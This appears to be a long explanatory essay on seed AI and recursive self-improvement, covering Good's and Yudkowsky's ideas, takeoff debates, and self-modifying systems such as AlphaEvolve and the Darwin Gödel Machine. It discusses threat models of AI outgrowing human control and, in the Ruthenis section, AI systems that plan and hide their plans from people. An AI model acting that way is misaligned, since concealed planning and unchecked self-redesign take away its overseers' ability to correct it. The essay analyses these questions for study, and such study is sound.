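# Seed AI and deep learning: whether present AI systems show what a self-improving AI could do

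## What a seed AI is, and how deep learning differs from it

A seed AI is a hypothetical AI that starts with modest abilities and becomes far more capable mainly by repeatedly improving its own design. Today's leading AI systems come instead from deep learning, a method in which a computer adjusts the numerical parameters of a large artificial neural network until the network does well at some task. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

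People who think about the future of AI disagree about how much we can learn from LLMs about a seed AI. Some say very little, because engineers build LLMs differently, because deep learning lacks some crucial algorithm, or because present systems have not begun to improve themselves. Others think a self-improving AI will come from enlarging present systems and handing AI research over to them. The answer depends largely on what one means by a seed AI. The people who first worked on the idea meant something fairly specific, a program that its makers understood.

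### Good's argument

The idea is older than the name. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain would contain so little mechanism that someone could easily program it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opens his survey of self-improving software with this passage (Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*), but Turing's child gets better through lessons. The British statistician I. J. Good added the thought that a machine might get better through design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. His argument then runs roughly like this:

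1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any human.
3. So it could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

If humans designed the first such machine, step 3 is plausible, because a better designer than they are should be able to improve on their best work. Step 4 also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. Otherwise the sequence dies out. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this premise explicit. Yampolskiy reports it as the "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. If the thesis is true and one AI can make a slightly better one, superintelligence follows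 after enough generations. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not defend the premise.

Good's argument requires only that a machine be good at making machines. It doesn't have to read or edit its own program, and Good did not have a tidy hand-written program in mind. An earlier version of the argument appears in Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Perceptrons were the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks. In the same report, Good considered the objection that nobody can imitate intelligence without first understanding it. He thought this was not conclusive, since one might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. By 1965 he expected that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be ["ultraparallel"](), doing very many things at once, and he wrote of an instructor who would teach it much as one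 would a child. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, claimed the term as his own and defined it. His definition has three parts:

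- The AI understands its own source code, the human-readable text of the program it runs.
- It can rewrite that source code, and its own architecture too.
- The rewriting makes it more intelligent, and it uses the added intelligence to rewrite itself again.

Yudkowsky expected the loop to run until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, which it could use to build more hardware quickly. He later explained Good's "intelligence explosion" on his website as the idea of an AI smart enough to rewrite itself. That is narrower than Good's idea of a machine that designs machines, whether or not any of them counts as "itself".

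An example Yudkowsky gave in 2008 shows why he cared about the difference. If someone asks an AI to write a chess program, it uses what it knows to write the program and is no smarter afterwards. Now suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories, and its own memory happens to run on X. The task looks like any other programming job, but the AI can then put the new algorithm into its own code and tackle every later problem with a better memory, including the problem of improving its memory further. Humans have invented writing, science and computers, all of which help them invent more, but they cannot edit the basic workings of their brains.

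This loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Under Yampolskiy's strict definition, a system that buys more memory of the type it already has does not qualify, because it gets faster without getting better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify. A system that rewrites its own code may also stop improving. His example is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. It might gain about 20% in efficiency on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more, and it cannot invent a better method of compiling. There is a separate dispute about how growth would proceed in a system that could invent such methods, in which one side uses differential equations and the other argues from diminishing returns.

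In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that an AI needs more than access to its own code. It must also be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He expected the real acceleration to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. This condition is demanding, and it differs from the 1999 definition, since a system might read its own source code and have no idea what to change, while a superb AI researcher might have no special insight into its own workings. The textbook condition makes the seed AI more like Good's machine again, because what matters is skill at making AI.

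Accounts differ on how capable a seed AI must be at the start. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that begins with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own code without human intervention until it reaches or passes the human level. Yudkowsky's own estimates suggest that humans would have to do much more of the work, and that the seed would already be a mind of some sort. In another mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% for making it self-improving and 10% for making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that is safe and benevolent. In 2008 he added that programmers would have to help the young AI improve until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

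*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", listed what a project should achieve first. The parts should work in isolation, and then they should all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. Yudkowsky called the thought choreographed because the programmers would have worked out exactly how it would go and set up all the machinery beforehand, leaving nothing spontaneous or emergent.

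Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a draft of a book chapter published in 2007, called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain everything, and counted neural networks as an example. He thought they were generic tools that people could train on any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power" (roughly, any problem where small steps towards a solution are easy enough to find with the computers at hand), but no substitute for a mind with many specialised parts. The condition about computing power stands out today because researchers have since gained enormous amounts of it.

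### What deep learning produces

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The first layer takes numbers that represent the input, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces the output. GPT-3, a large network that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. At the start of training the weights are random, so the output is useless.

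In the first stage of training an LLM, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then compares this guess with what actually came next. The usual measure of error is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right continuation. If p was 0.1, the error (with natural logarithms) is about 2.3; if p was 0.5, it is about 0.7. For each weight w the computer works out how a small change would affect the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

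new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over vast amounts of text. Because people wrote most of that text, this stage is a form of imitation learning. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward. The weights are then adjusted to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model can learn methods that no human text contains.

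People write the training code, which specifies the network's architecture, the data and the learning procedure. Its core may be a few thousand lines or fewer, and it contains no instructions for translating French or finding a bug. Whatever procedures the finished model uses for these tasks were produced by training and are stored in its weights. Researchers can read every weight and still be unable to explain how the model does most of what it does. An LLM's thoughts are about as far from "choreographed" as a program's could be. Among the early proposals, the closest to deep learning is Turing's child machine, which would start with little built-in mechanism and receive a great deal of education.

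In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, one reader objected that Yudkowsky imagined an AI mostly "written in the code". He thought it more likely that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI might still build a better successor, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. His description fits LLMs remarkably well, and his doubt about the "self" part has since become one of the main arguments for treating trained networks and seed AIs as different things.

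Yudkowsky's definition assumes that an AI has one text, its source code, which makes it what it is and which it could come to understand. In an LLM, either the training code or the weights could fill that role. The training code is short and readable, but rewriting it means training a new network at great expense. The thinking happens in the weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. So whether an LLM could "understand and rewrite its own source code" depends on which of these counts as the source code.

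### Why researchers expected a program they understood

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a reason why people had expected a seed AI to be a program its designers understood (*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*). In 2003, they wrote, deep learning did not work, and nothing else worked all that well either, so it was a reasonable guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. For someone who did understand it, the obvious route to superintelligence would be to build a small, simple, clean AI and let it take over the hard work of improving itself. They meant "small" and "clean" in comparison with the large, opaque networks of deep learning, which is compatible with the complicated "supersystem" of *Levels of Organization*. They also denied that Yudkowsky had wanted to code everything by hand. In their account,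 the designers would only have had to understand intelligence well enough not to leave the whole job to a blind search through possible weights.

Instead, researchers gained little understanding of intelligence but found relatively brute-force methods that produced a lot of it anyway. Soares, who narrates the post, grants that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far deep learning might go. He says they deserve less credit as forecasters than people who backed it before late 2015 or early 2016, particularly Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. At a conference in January 2015, Soares had put the chance that deep learning would go "all the way" at between 10 and 40%. He and Yudkowsky took that possibility more seriously after DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

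Soares and Bensinger do not concede that any of this damages the argument from recursive self-improvement. They say MIRI talked about self-improvement around 2008 because it was arguing with people who thought that AI could never far exceed humans, or that growth would carry on much as before once AI arrived. Self-improvement was the conservative reply because it gave AI a way to surpass humans even if nothing else did. Then AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, far surpassed human players by practising against itself, without redesigning its own code. The main change in Soares's view was that he came to think humans might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it does much self-improvement, though he still thought self-improvement might well play an important early part.

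AlphaZero supports their argument less than they suggest. It shows that a machine can far surpass humans at a board game without recursive self-improvement, which supports their conclusion that AI can go far beyond us. But it isn't evidence about what happens when an AI starts to improve its own design, because AlphaZero never did so.

A reader who replied to the post also disputed the history. He pointed out that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI, so self-improvement could hardly have been just a way of making a point to sceptics. He cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Older documents support his account. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out the steps to smarter-than-human intelligence and stated that he assumed the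 method would be a seed AI. In September 2021, an editor marked the AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* page as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build one.

The reply seems right about the history. Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, says he was not there at the time, and he also acknowledges in his post that seed AI was Yudkowsky's "top guess" before deep learning took off. But the plan to build a seed AI rested on an engineering forecast that understanding would come before powerful AI, and that forecast has held up badly. Good's argument does not depend on that forecast. It assumes a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and it would apply just as well to one that its makers had trained and did not understand.

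## Four ways in which present systems could bear on a seed AI

If Good's machine could be a trained network, today's networks might matter to a seed AI simply by turning into one. They could also matter in other ways. A present system could:

- become the seed, if further training, better tools and its own efforts turn it into an AI that improves its own design;
- build the seed, by doing some or all of the research and programming behind a different AI;
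- be evidence about the seed, because the two share a mechanism or run into the same limit;
- supply the seed with chips, data or money.

A present system could bear on a seed AI in one of these ways without the others. Suppose a language model writes excellent programs but can't make sense of its own weights, and no amount of training would turn it into a seed AI. It might still build one, if a company used it to write the code for a quite different kind of AI that went on to improve itself. Video games were never going to do AI research, but they supplied hardware for it, because players' demand for better graphics paid for chips on which researchers later trained neural networks. The model wings that the Wright brothers tested in a wind tunnel in 1901 provided only evidence. They never carried anyone, but the brothers learned a lot from them about full-size wings, because air flows over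 both in much the same way.

If a present system becomes a seed AI, it is almost certain to be evidence about that seed AI, since it is an early version of the same system. But even if LLMs never become a seed AI, they might still build one, and we might still learn about one by studying them.

### The path and the power

People also confuse two hypotheses about seed AI. The first is that a particular line of research, such as scaling deep learning, will lead to a seed AI. The second is that a seed AI, once it exists, will become vastly more capable than people. Someone can believe either without the other. They might expect LLMs to start improving themselves but run out of improvements after a modest gain. Or they might think that deep learning will not lead to a seed AI, but that the first seed AI, built some other way, will become far more capable than people within a year or two.

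If LLMs stopped improving tomorrow, that would be strong evidence against the path through LLMs, but much weaker evidence about how powerful a seed AI of some other design would be. A run of successes for LLMs makes the path through LLMs more likely, but it doesn't show whether gains would continue once an AI did the research itself. The hypotheses are somewhat connected, because growth will be slower if every improvement requires months of training in a data centre than if an AI can edit a small program in seconds. What we learn about the path should therefore affect how fast we expect growth to be, but that inference needs an argument, which people often leave out.

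### When an observation is evidence

An observation E is evidence between two hypotheses if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that deep learning leads to a seed AI, and H₂ the hypothesis that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H₁ after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under H₁ to its probability under H₂. Suppose an LLM learns to find faults in large programs, and that this had a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.6 under H₂ (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 1.5, so someone who gave H₁ a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 3 to 8, which is about 27%.

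An observation has no bearing if it is exactly as probable whichever hypothesis is true, which makes the ratio exactly 1. That can be a reasonable claim about a single observation, such as the colour of the cabinets in a data centre. It is much harder to defend for present AI systems in general, because it would have to be true of their successes, their failures, their costs and their rate of improvement. Many arguments for irrelevance support only the more modest claim that present systems have a weak bearing, meaning that the ratios are close to 1.

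Weak evidence can accumulate if the observations are independent. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6. But the successes of LLMs are far from independent, since a model that passes one programming test will usually pass the next.

If a failure counts against a hypothesis, the corresponding success has to count in its favour. So a critic can't cite the mistakes of LLMs as a sign that deep learning lacks something and then dismiss their achievements as irrelevant. The two need not count equally, though, since failure at an easy task may be strong evidence even if success would have been very weak evidence.

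### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and a coding agent

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used special chips to search huge numbers of continuations, and it scored positions by rules that its engineers had worked out and tuned. It could not have become a seed AI or written one. It provides almost no evidence about the path, because a fast enough chess search was going to beat Kasparov whether or not anything like it leads to general intelligence. It is slightly better evidence about power, since it showed that machines can surpass the human level in a game that many people had regarded as a test of intellect.

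AlphaZero is harder to classify because its method is general but its domain is narrow. It mastered chess, shogi and Go with the same learning procedure, but each game has exact rules and a definite result, so the program could easily score vast numbers of practice games. As it improved, it produced better games to learn from. Its success is decent evidence about what a feedback loop can do when feedback is exact and easy to get, though AlphaZero never redesigned itself.

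A present coding agent is an LLM inside an ordinary program (a "scaffold") that lets it read files, run commands and keep notes. If it may edit the scaffold, it could write itself a better search tool, then use that tool to find relevant code faster and write a better testing tool. The scaffold and network, taken together as one system, are then improving their own design, and each gain may help with the next, although the network's weights haven't changed. Such gains will probably run out, as they did for Yampolskiy's compiler, unless the agent can also change the training code and someone pays for a new training run. The same agent could help to build a different AI, and its customers' fees could pay for that AI's chips. It may well matter in all four ways, but the case that it will become a seed AI is the weakest.

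### Christiano and Byrnes on what revenue shows

In 2023 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes, disagreed online about whether the sales of AI systems are evidence about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Christiano thought takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. People who expected a fast takeoff thought AI would earn less beforehand but did not say how much less, so Christiano proposed a range for them, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely.

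There are six such steps. Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, so the world had gone through two of the six without a takeoff. As he read the two views, this had a probability of 2/3 under the fast view and was practically certain under the slow one. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2, in favour of a slow takeoff. At $100 billion it would be 3. A later participant in the dispute put AI companies' revenue at about 0.4% of American GDP, which is more than $100 billion. Christiano complained that believers in fast takeoff did not acknowledge any of this as evidence against their view.

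Byrnes thought the calculation was invalid. He didn't regard LLMs as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do roughly any intellectual work that people can. He compared his belief in fast takeoff to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to treat the law as implicitly giving equal probability to every order of magnitude from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the measured half-life as evidence against it. A physicist who accepts the law predicts the half-life from other knowledge of nuclear physics. Byrnes would likewise forecast the revenue of LLMs from their abilities and the size of the markets, without using his views on takeoff.

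Christiano replied that takeoff speed is at issue. If systems that Byrnes refuses to call AGI transform the economy before AGI arrives, takeoff was slow, whatever we call the systems. Predicting a fast takeoff therefore means predicting that those systems won't transform the economy. Byrnes suggested that they might level off after changing the world about as much as the internet or the printing press did. Christiano asked where they would level off, and why they could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Without an answer, believers in fast takeoff would never have to revise their view as the systems' economic impact grew.

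Byrnes also argued that there was never much doubt that AI short of AGI could earn a billion dollars, so reaching that figure is hardly evidence for either side. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and people had used free translation software since the 1990s, even though it was bad. The disputed prediction was about tens of trillions of dollars. He granted that anyone surprised by what LLMs can do, himself included, had to revise their views, but he didn't think the revenue gave them any further reason to.

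Christiano did not think it had been so obvious that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or help software engineers. He used revenue as a rough measure of how general the automation was, and said that if revenue kept rising every year, he would become more sceptical of any deep divide between LLMs and "real" intelligence.

Byrnes is right that a theory doesn't have to predict everything, and the even spread over six steps was Christiano's invention. But the tritium analogy doesn't let him avoid the likelihood ratio. To say that a theory has no implications for an observation is to claim that the observation is equally probable whether the theory is true or false, and that claim may be wrong. It is plausible for tritium, but for takeoff speed it can't hold at every level of AI's impact, since a fast takeoff nearly by definition excludes a world that AI has already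 transformed. The analogy works much better for the hypothesis about power, because how capable a seed AI would become, if someone built one, has very little to do with how many people subscribe to chatbots.

### Ruthenis's argument that LLMs are the wrong kind of system

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, made a broader claim of irrelevance. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Some researchers had studied LLMs, found no sign that they secretly plot against their users, and concluded that AGI would be easier to align than others feared. Ruthenis accepted what they had found about LLMs and rejected what they concluded about AGI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

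1. The worry about AGI is a worry about systems that can do what humans do: model the world, plan towards goals, and hide the plans when that helps.
2. Inventing whole new fields of science requires the same ability.
3. LLMs do not have it.
4. So LLMs and AGI are different kinds of system, and we can't tell how an AGI would behave from how LLMs behave.

Present systems may be a poor guide to a seed AI even though both are called AI, just as nobody would draw conclusions about LLMs from the hand-written computer opponents in the shooting games of the early 2000s. Ruthenis concluded that developers could safely make LLMs a thousand times larger, but that these LLMs would not revolutionise science, because the same limit that makes them safe also restricts what they can do. If researchers find a way round that limit, AI will become both more capable and more dangerous, perhaps through a small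 change of architecture that nobody recognises as important.

Ruthenis infers from the third premise, an observation about LLMs, that LLMs are not on the path to AGI. Ruthenis therefore uses present systems as evidence about the path, but denies that they are evidence about the character of an AGI that comes by some other path. The premise was about the LLMs of 2023. If later systems built on LLMs do make plans and conceal them, they belong with humans and AGI by the standard of this argument, and what we learn about them is relevant.

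Readers criticised other parts of the argument in the comments. One objected to the sharp line between AGI and everything else, and preferred to ask how much goal-directedness a system needs to reach a given level of ability. LLMs became useful without being as goal-directed as a chimpanzee. This could have turned out otherwise, so it is some evidence against the second premise.

Another reader pointed out that an LLM can plan in writing. It computes each word or piece of a word in one "forward pass" through the network. A model too weak to work out a scheme within a single pass might still do powerful research by writing out its reasoning step by step, where people can read it. The reader put the chance that AI capable of automating research would work this way at around 15%, and someone else thought the chance was far higher. Ruthenis replied that an LLM used this way might no longer be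 a "mere" LLM, and in any case expected it to need so much computation that a new architecture would arrive first. That expectation looks less likely to be right now that developers routinely train models to reason at length in text before they answer.

The best objection to the comparison with humans was that one could just as well generalise that humans tend to care about other humans and have not destroyed the world, and conclude that an AGI would be the same. An analogy is useful only if the same causes operate on both sides. An engineer can learn about a spring from an analogue computer because roughly the same differential equations govern both. Ruthenis had not identified a mechanism that future AI would share with humans and that LLMs lack. Anyone who argues from LLMs to a seed AI likewise has to identify the mechanism or limit that the two share.

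Ruthenis conceded that the title may have been too strong, and agreed that present systems provide some information about how training shapes a network. Ruthenis still held that what happens in an LLM's forward pass need not capture everything that matters in an AGI's thinking, so it is rash to assume that an AGI would share an LLM's limitations. This implies only that present systems bear weakly on AGI, which is much easier to accept than the title.

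A later review of the post argued that fairly simple, generic methods now do well at so many kinds of tasks that they probably capture some of the brain's key algorithms. The reviewer still agreed with Ruthenis that the good behaviour of present models is not very reassuring, reasoning that the theories that predict a catastrophe from more capable AI also predict that present AI would behave about as well as it does. This is the right way to argue for a likelihood ratio near 1, because it shows that we should expect the behaviour we see whether or not those theories are true.

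### From alignment to capability

If an AGI need not share the limitations of LLMs, a seed AI need not share them either. So an LLM's failure at a task is only weak evidence that a self-improving AI of another design would fail at it too.

If one AI can find a fault in a program, then machines can do that, and a more capable AI could presumably run the first one as a tool. Present abilities therefore set a minimum for what a seed AI could do. There is no such minimum for good behaviour, because one AI behaving well doesn't mean that another will. So someone can accept that present systems provide nearly no data about alignment and still think they provide a fair amount about capability.

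Whether a limit of present systems would also apply to a seed AI depends on where the limit comes from. If LLMs need far more examples than people do to learn something new, their learning algorithm may be the cause, and a system with a different design might not have this limit. Other limits come from the world, such as the time and computation that experiments take and the years needed to build a chip factory. A seed AI would face these even if it had nothing in common with a neural network, so experience with present systems is relevant to it.

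Ruthenis also judged capability by whether an AI could run the whole loop of research alone, finding out what it needed to know, applying it and going on to the next problem. A reader had brought up a DeepMind project that used deep learning to predict 2.2 million new crystals, but Ruthenis was unimpressed because people had chosen the problem and would decide what to do with the results. When the reader asked what would count as evidence against this view, Ruthenis described an AI that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software, recognises it, derives new theory to deal with it, and ends up with a working program. AIs would have to do this routinely and in most fields.

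In a later post, *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis claimed that LLMs were still about as bad as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5 at staying on target once a task became complicated, and that software agents broke down when a codebase became complex enough. This is a claim about the agents of the time, and better agents can refute it. By making it, Ruthenis also concedes that present systems are relevant to the path, since testing LLMs would be pointless if the results could not be evidence.

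### Whether seed AI already exists

Some people think the question is out of date because seed AI already exists. In a LessWrong essay from around the end of 2025, one contributor argued that Anthropic's Claude models met the old definition. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and the company uses the criticisms to train the model further. Claude thus improves through its own thinking. The essayist added that all the leading developers do something similar, and that people were raising the standard for "seed AI" to avoid admitting that something had met it.

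Several replies were about what "seed AI" means. One commenter said that words mean what people use them to mean, and that people have mostly used "seed AI" for an AI that improves itself fast. The commenter argued that people coined the term to describe a particular danger, and that blurring it by applying it to systems that don't pose that danger yet would be harmful. The commenter may be right about usage, but that doesn't settle how much Claude's improvement depended on Claude.

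One person responded that people did a great deal of selection and engineering to make sure the training helped. Another noted that LLMs had been improving quickly before 2022 through human work, and saw no clear sign that Claude was improving faster than it would have without its own contribution. A third distinguished self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. A model that learns to notice its own mistakes gets better at solving problems, but the procedure that taught it to do so stays the same. The improvement would be recursive only if the model used its new skill to do AI research.

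The last of these objections is the strongest. In the training the essay described, people designed the procedure and the model supplied some of the material. The essayist replied that almost every fast-moving project would slow down if developers removed the self-generated feedback. That is probably true, but losing any important input, such as electricity, would also slow them down. The evidence would be stronger if a model's help made its successor better at helping, by enough to speed up the next round as well.

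Another participant suggested that Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, models and hardware, might be called a "Seed AI equivalent", but that it would not qualify without its researchers. On this view, the company is the system that improves itself, and it comes closer to being a seed AI as its models take over more of the researchers' work. The change could be gradual, and people might still disagree about whether to call the company a seed AI long after its models had taken over most of that work.

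## The argument that trained networks cannot redesign themselves

Suppose Anthropic's models did take over all the work of its researchers. Some people would still deny that an LLM could be a seed AI, because they think a trained network can't redesign itself, however clever it is. LessWrong's old wiki text on seed AI contained a version of this claim: neural networks, like large hand-coded projects, would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody had designed them to do it. In 2023 a contributor to the site developed the point into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

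1. A seed AI gets better by understanding its own design and rewriting it.
2. A deep network's abilities lie in its weights.
3. People can't read the weights as a design, and neither can the network.
4. So a deep network can't improve itself in the way a seed AI would.
5. The alternative is to train a better network, and every new training run takes a lot of time and money.
6. So deep learning may produce feedback loops, but they will be slow and expensive.

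Many people expected a fast takeoff mainly because they expected recursive self-improvement. The contributor also argued that these people should now think a fast takeoff less likely if AGI comes from deep learning and deep learning doesn't allow that kind of self-improvement. The contributor granted that some future AI might understand a network of a quadrillion weights as easily as a programmer understands a ten-line script. But such an AI would already be far beyond the human level, so this ability couldn't explain how it got there.

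Another participant explained that weights are awkward to work with because a network mixes code and data in the same numbers. In a conventional program, one can improve the code without thinking much about the data.

### The training code as source code

One reader replied that the weights are more like compiled code. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces. To change a program, they edit its source code and compile it again. For an LLM, the source code would be the training code, which LLMs can read and edit, and "compiling" it would mean training a new network.

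Training code is less useful for understanding a network than source code is for understanding a conventional program. Someone who knows a program's source code can often work out what the compiled version will do, but nobody can work out from the training code what mistakes a network will make. An AI that studied its own training code would learn how its makers produced it, but not much about how it thinks.

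An AI may not need to read its own weights to build a better AI. Human researchers have built steadily better networks without being able to read the weights of the old ones. They change the training code, train a network and see whether it does better. An AI could work the same way, though it is unclear whether it could invent a new kind of AI like this. So the first premise fits Yudkowsky's 1999 definition, but Good's argument needs only an AI that is better than people at designing AIs.

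Present models also seem better at writing code than at setting weights. In the tests reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they could program a strategy for a game in ordinary code before they could set a network's weights to play it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, makes improvements by changing code. People give it a program, mark the parts it may change, and supply a second program that scores the results. LLMs from Google's Gemini family propose changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then includes good versions in later prompts so that the LLMs can build on them. Google DeepMind used it on a routine for multiplying large matrices that is used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplications into smaller ones. The company reported that this made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's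 training time by 1%.

Gemini helped shorten Gemini's training, but people chose the routine and its test, and they left the learning procedure unchanged. Training a network in 1% less time does not make it better at designing routines. AlphaEvolve became better at improving things only to the extent that Google spent the saved time on further training.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a bolder claim by the Chinese company MiniMax. Over more than 100 rounds, its model M2.7 analysed a model's coding failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% gain, but measured it on internal tests. People still set the goals and made the critical decisions.

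### The cost of another training run

If the training code is the source code, time and money become a more serious objection, because compiling a program takes minutes and training a frontier network can take months. The contributor of 2023 said a run costs between tens of millions and billions of dollars. Yudkowsky's AI could rewrite its memory algorithm and use the new one immediately, whereas an LLM that thought of a better one might have to wait for someone to train its successor. Another reader guessed that finding a design for AGI would take several thousand training runs at more than $2 million each, and gave this as one reason why explosive growth would require far more computing power.

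Training time limits how fast the self-improvement loop can go, however good the AI is at research. Suppose each generation takes six months of research and three months of training (the figures are made up). If AIs did the research instantly, a generation would take three months instead of nine, so progress would be at most three times as fast until somebody shortened the training.

But AIs can work on the training too, as AlphaEvolve did. It would take about 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time, but a better learning algorithm might save much more at once. Researchers also don't need a full-sized run to test every idea. They usually try ideas on small networks first, although some that work there fail on large ones.

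Some improvements don't need a new network, because developers can train an existing one a little further at a fraction of the original cost. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training examples and instructions for the update, and ordinary training then changed its weights permanently. People designed the procedure, but nobody had to start again from random weights. The fifth premise is therefore not true of all improvements. It may still be true of the biggest ones, since a radically new architecture usually needs a new network.

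### Agents that rewrite their own programs

Rewriting the scaffold, the ordinary program around the network, takes even less computation because the weights stay the same. The theoretical ideal for this sort of rewriting is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the 2000s. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. This is perhaps the nearest thing to an exact definition of a seed AI. It has not led to a practical system, because it is extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program will be useful in a world the program doesn't fully know. Recent systems test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

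The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, uses an LLM to propose several improved versions, and returns the one with the best score. The researchers then give the improver its own source code to improve. They score each new improver by its "meta-utility", an estimate of how much it improves programs for other tasks, and use the best one in the next round. Over a few rounds, the improvers got better when the LLM was GPT-4 but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

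What gets better here is an ability to improve programs, and the system applies that ability to itself, so the recursion is real. But it doesn't go very deep. People chose the tasks and the scoring, and the LLM's weights never change, so the improver can only find better ways of using the same LLM. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, accordingly class the Self-Taught Optimizer as only partly recursive. They think the best evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025 that keeps an archive of coding agents and breeds new ones from it:

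1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a change to itself, and edits a copy of its own code to make a child.
3. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench tasks scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so some of the improvement carried over from one benchmark to the other.

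The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of opening all of it, and to replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also tried again when a repair came out empty, and wrote several repairs so they could choose the best. An experienced programmer would probably have thought of most of this. The original agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, so there was plenty of room for easy improvements.

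People supplied the benchmarks, the rules for the archive and the LLM, whose weights stayed the same throughout. To test whether the agents nevertheless got better at improving agents, the researchers ran a version in which the parents' improvements did not affect how well they could design children. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, less than the full system, so better parents do seem to have produced better children. On Polyglot the full system scored 38% and this version 28%, a difference of only five tasks out of 50.

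A version without the open-ended archive did much worse, scoring 23% on SWE-bench. People wrote the archive procedure and the agents couldn't edit it, so the system couldn't improve the part that mattered most for its success.

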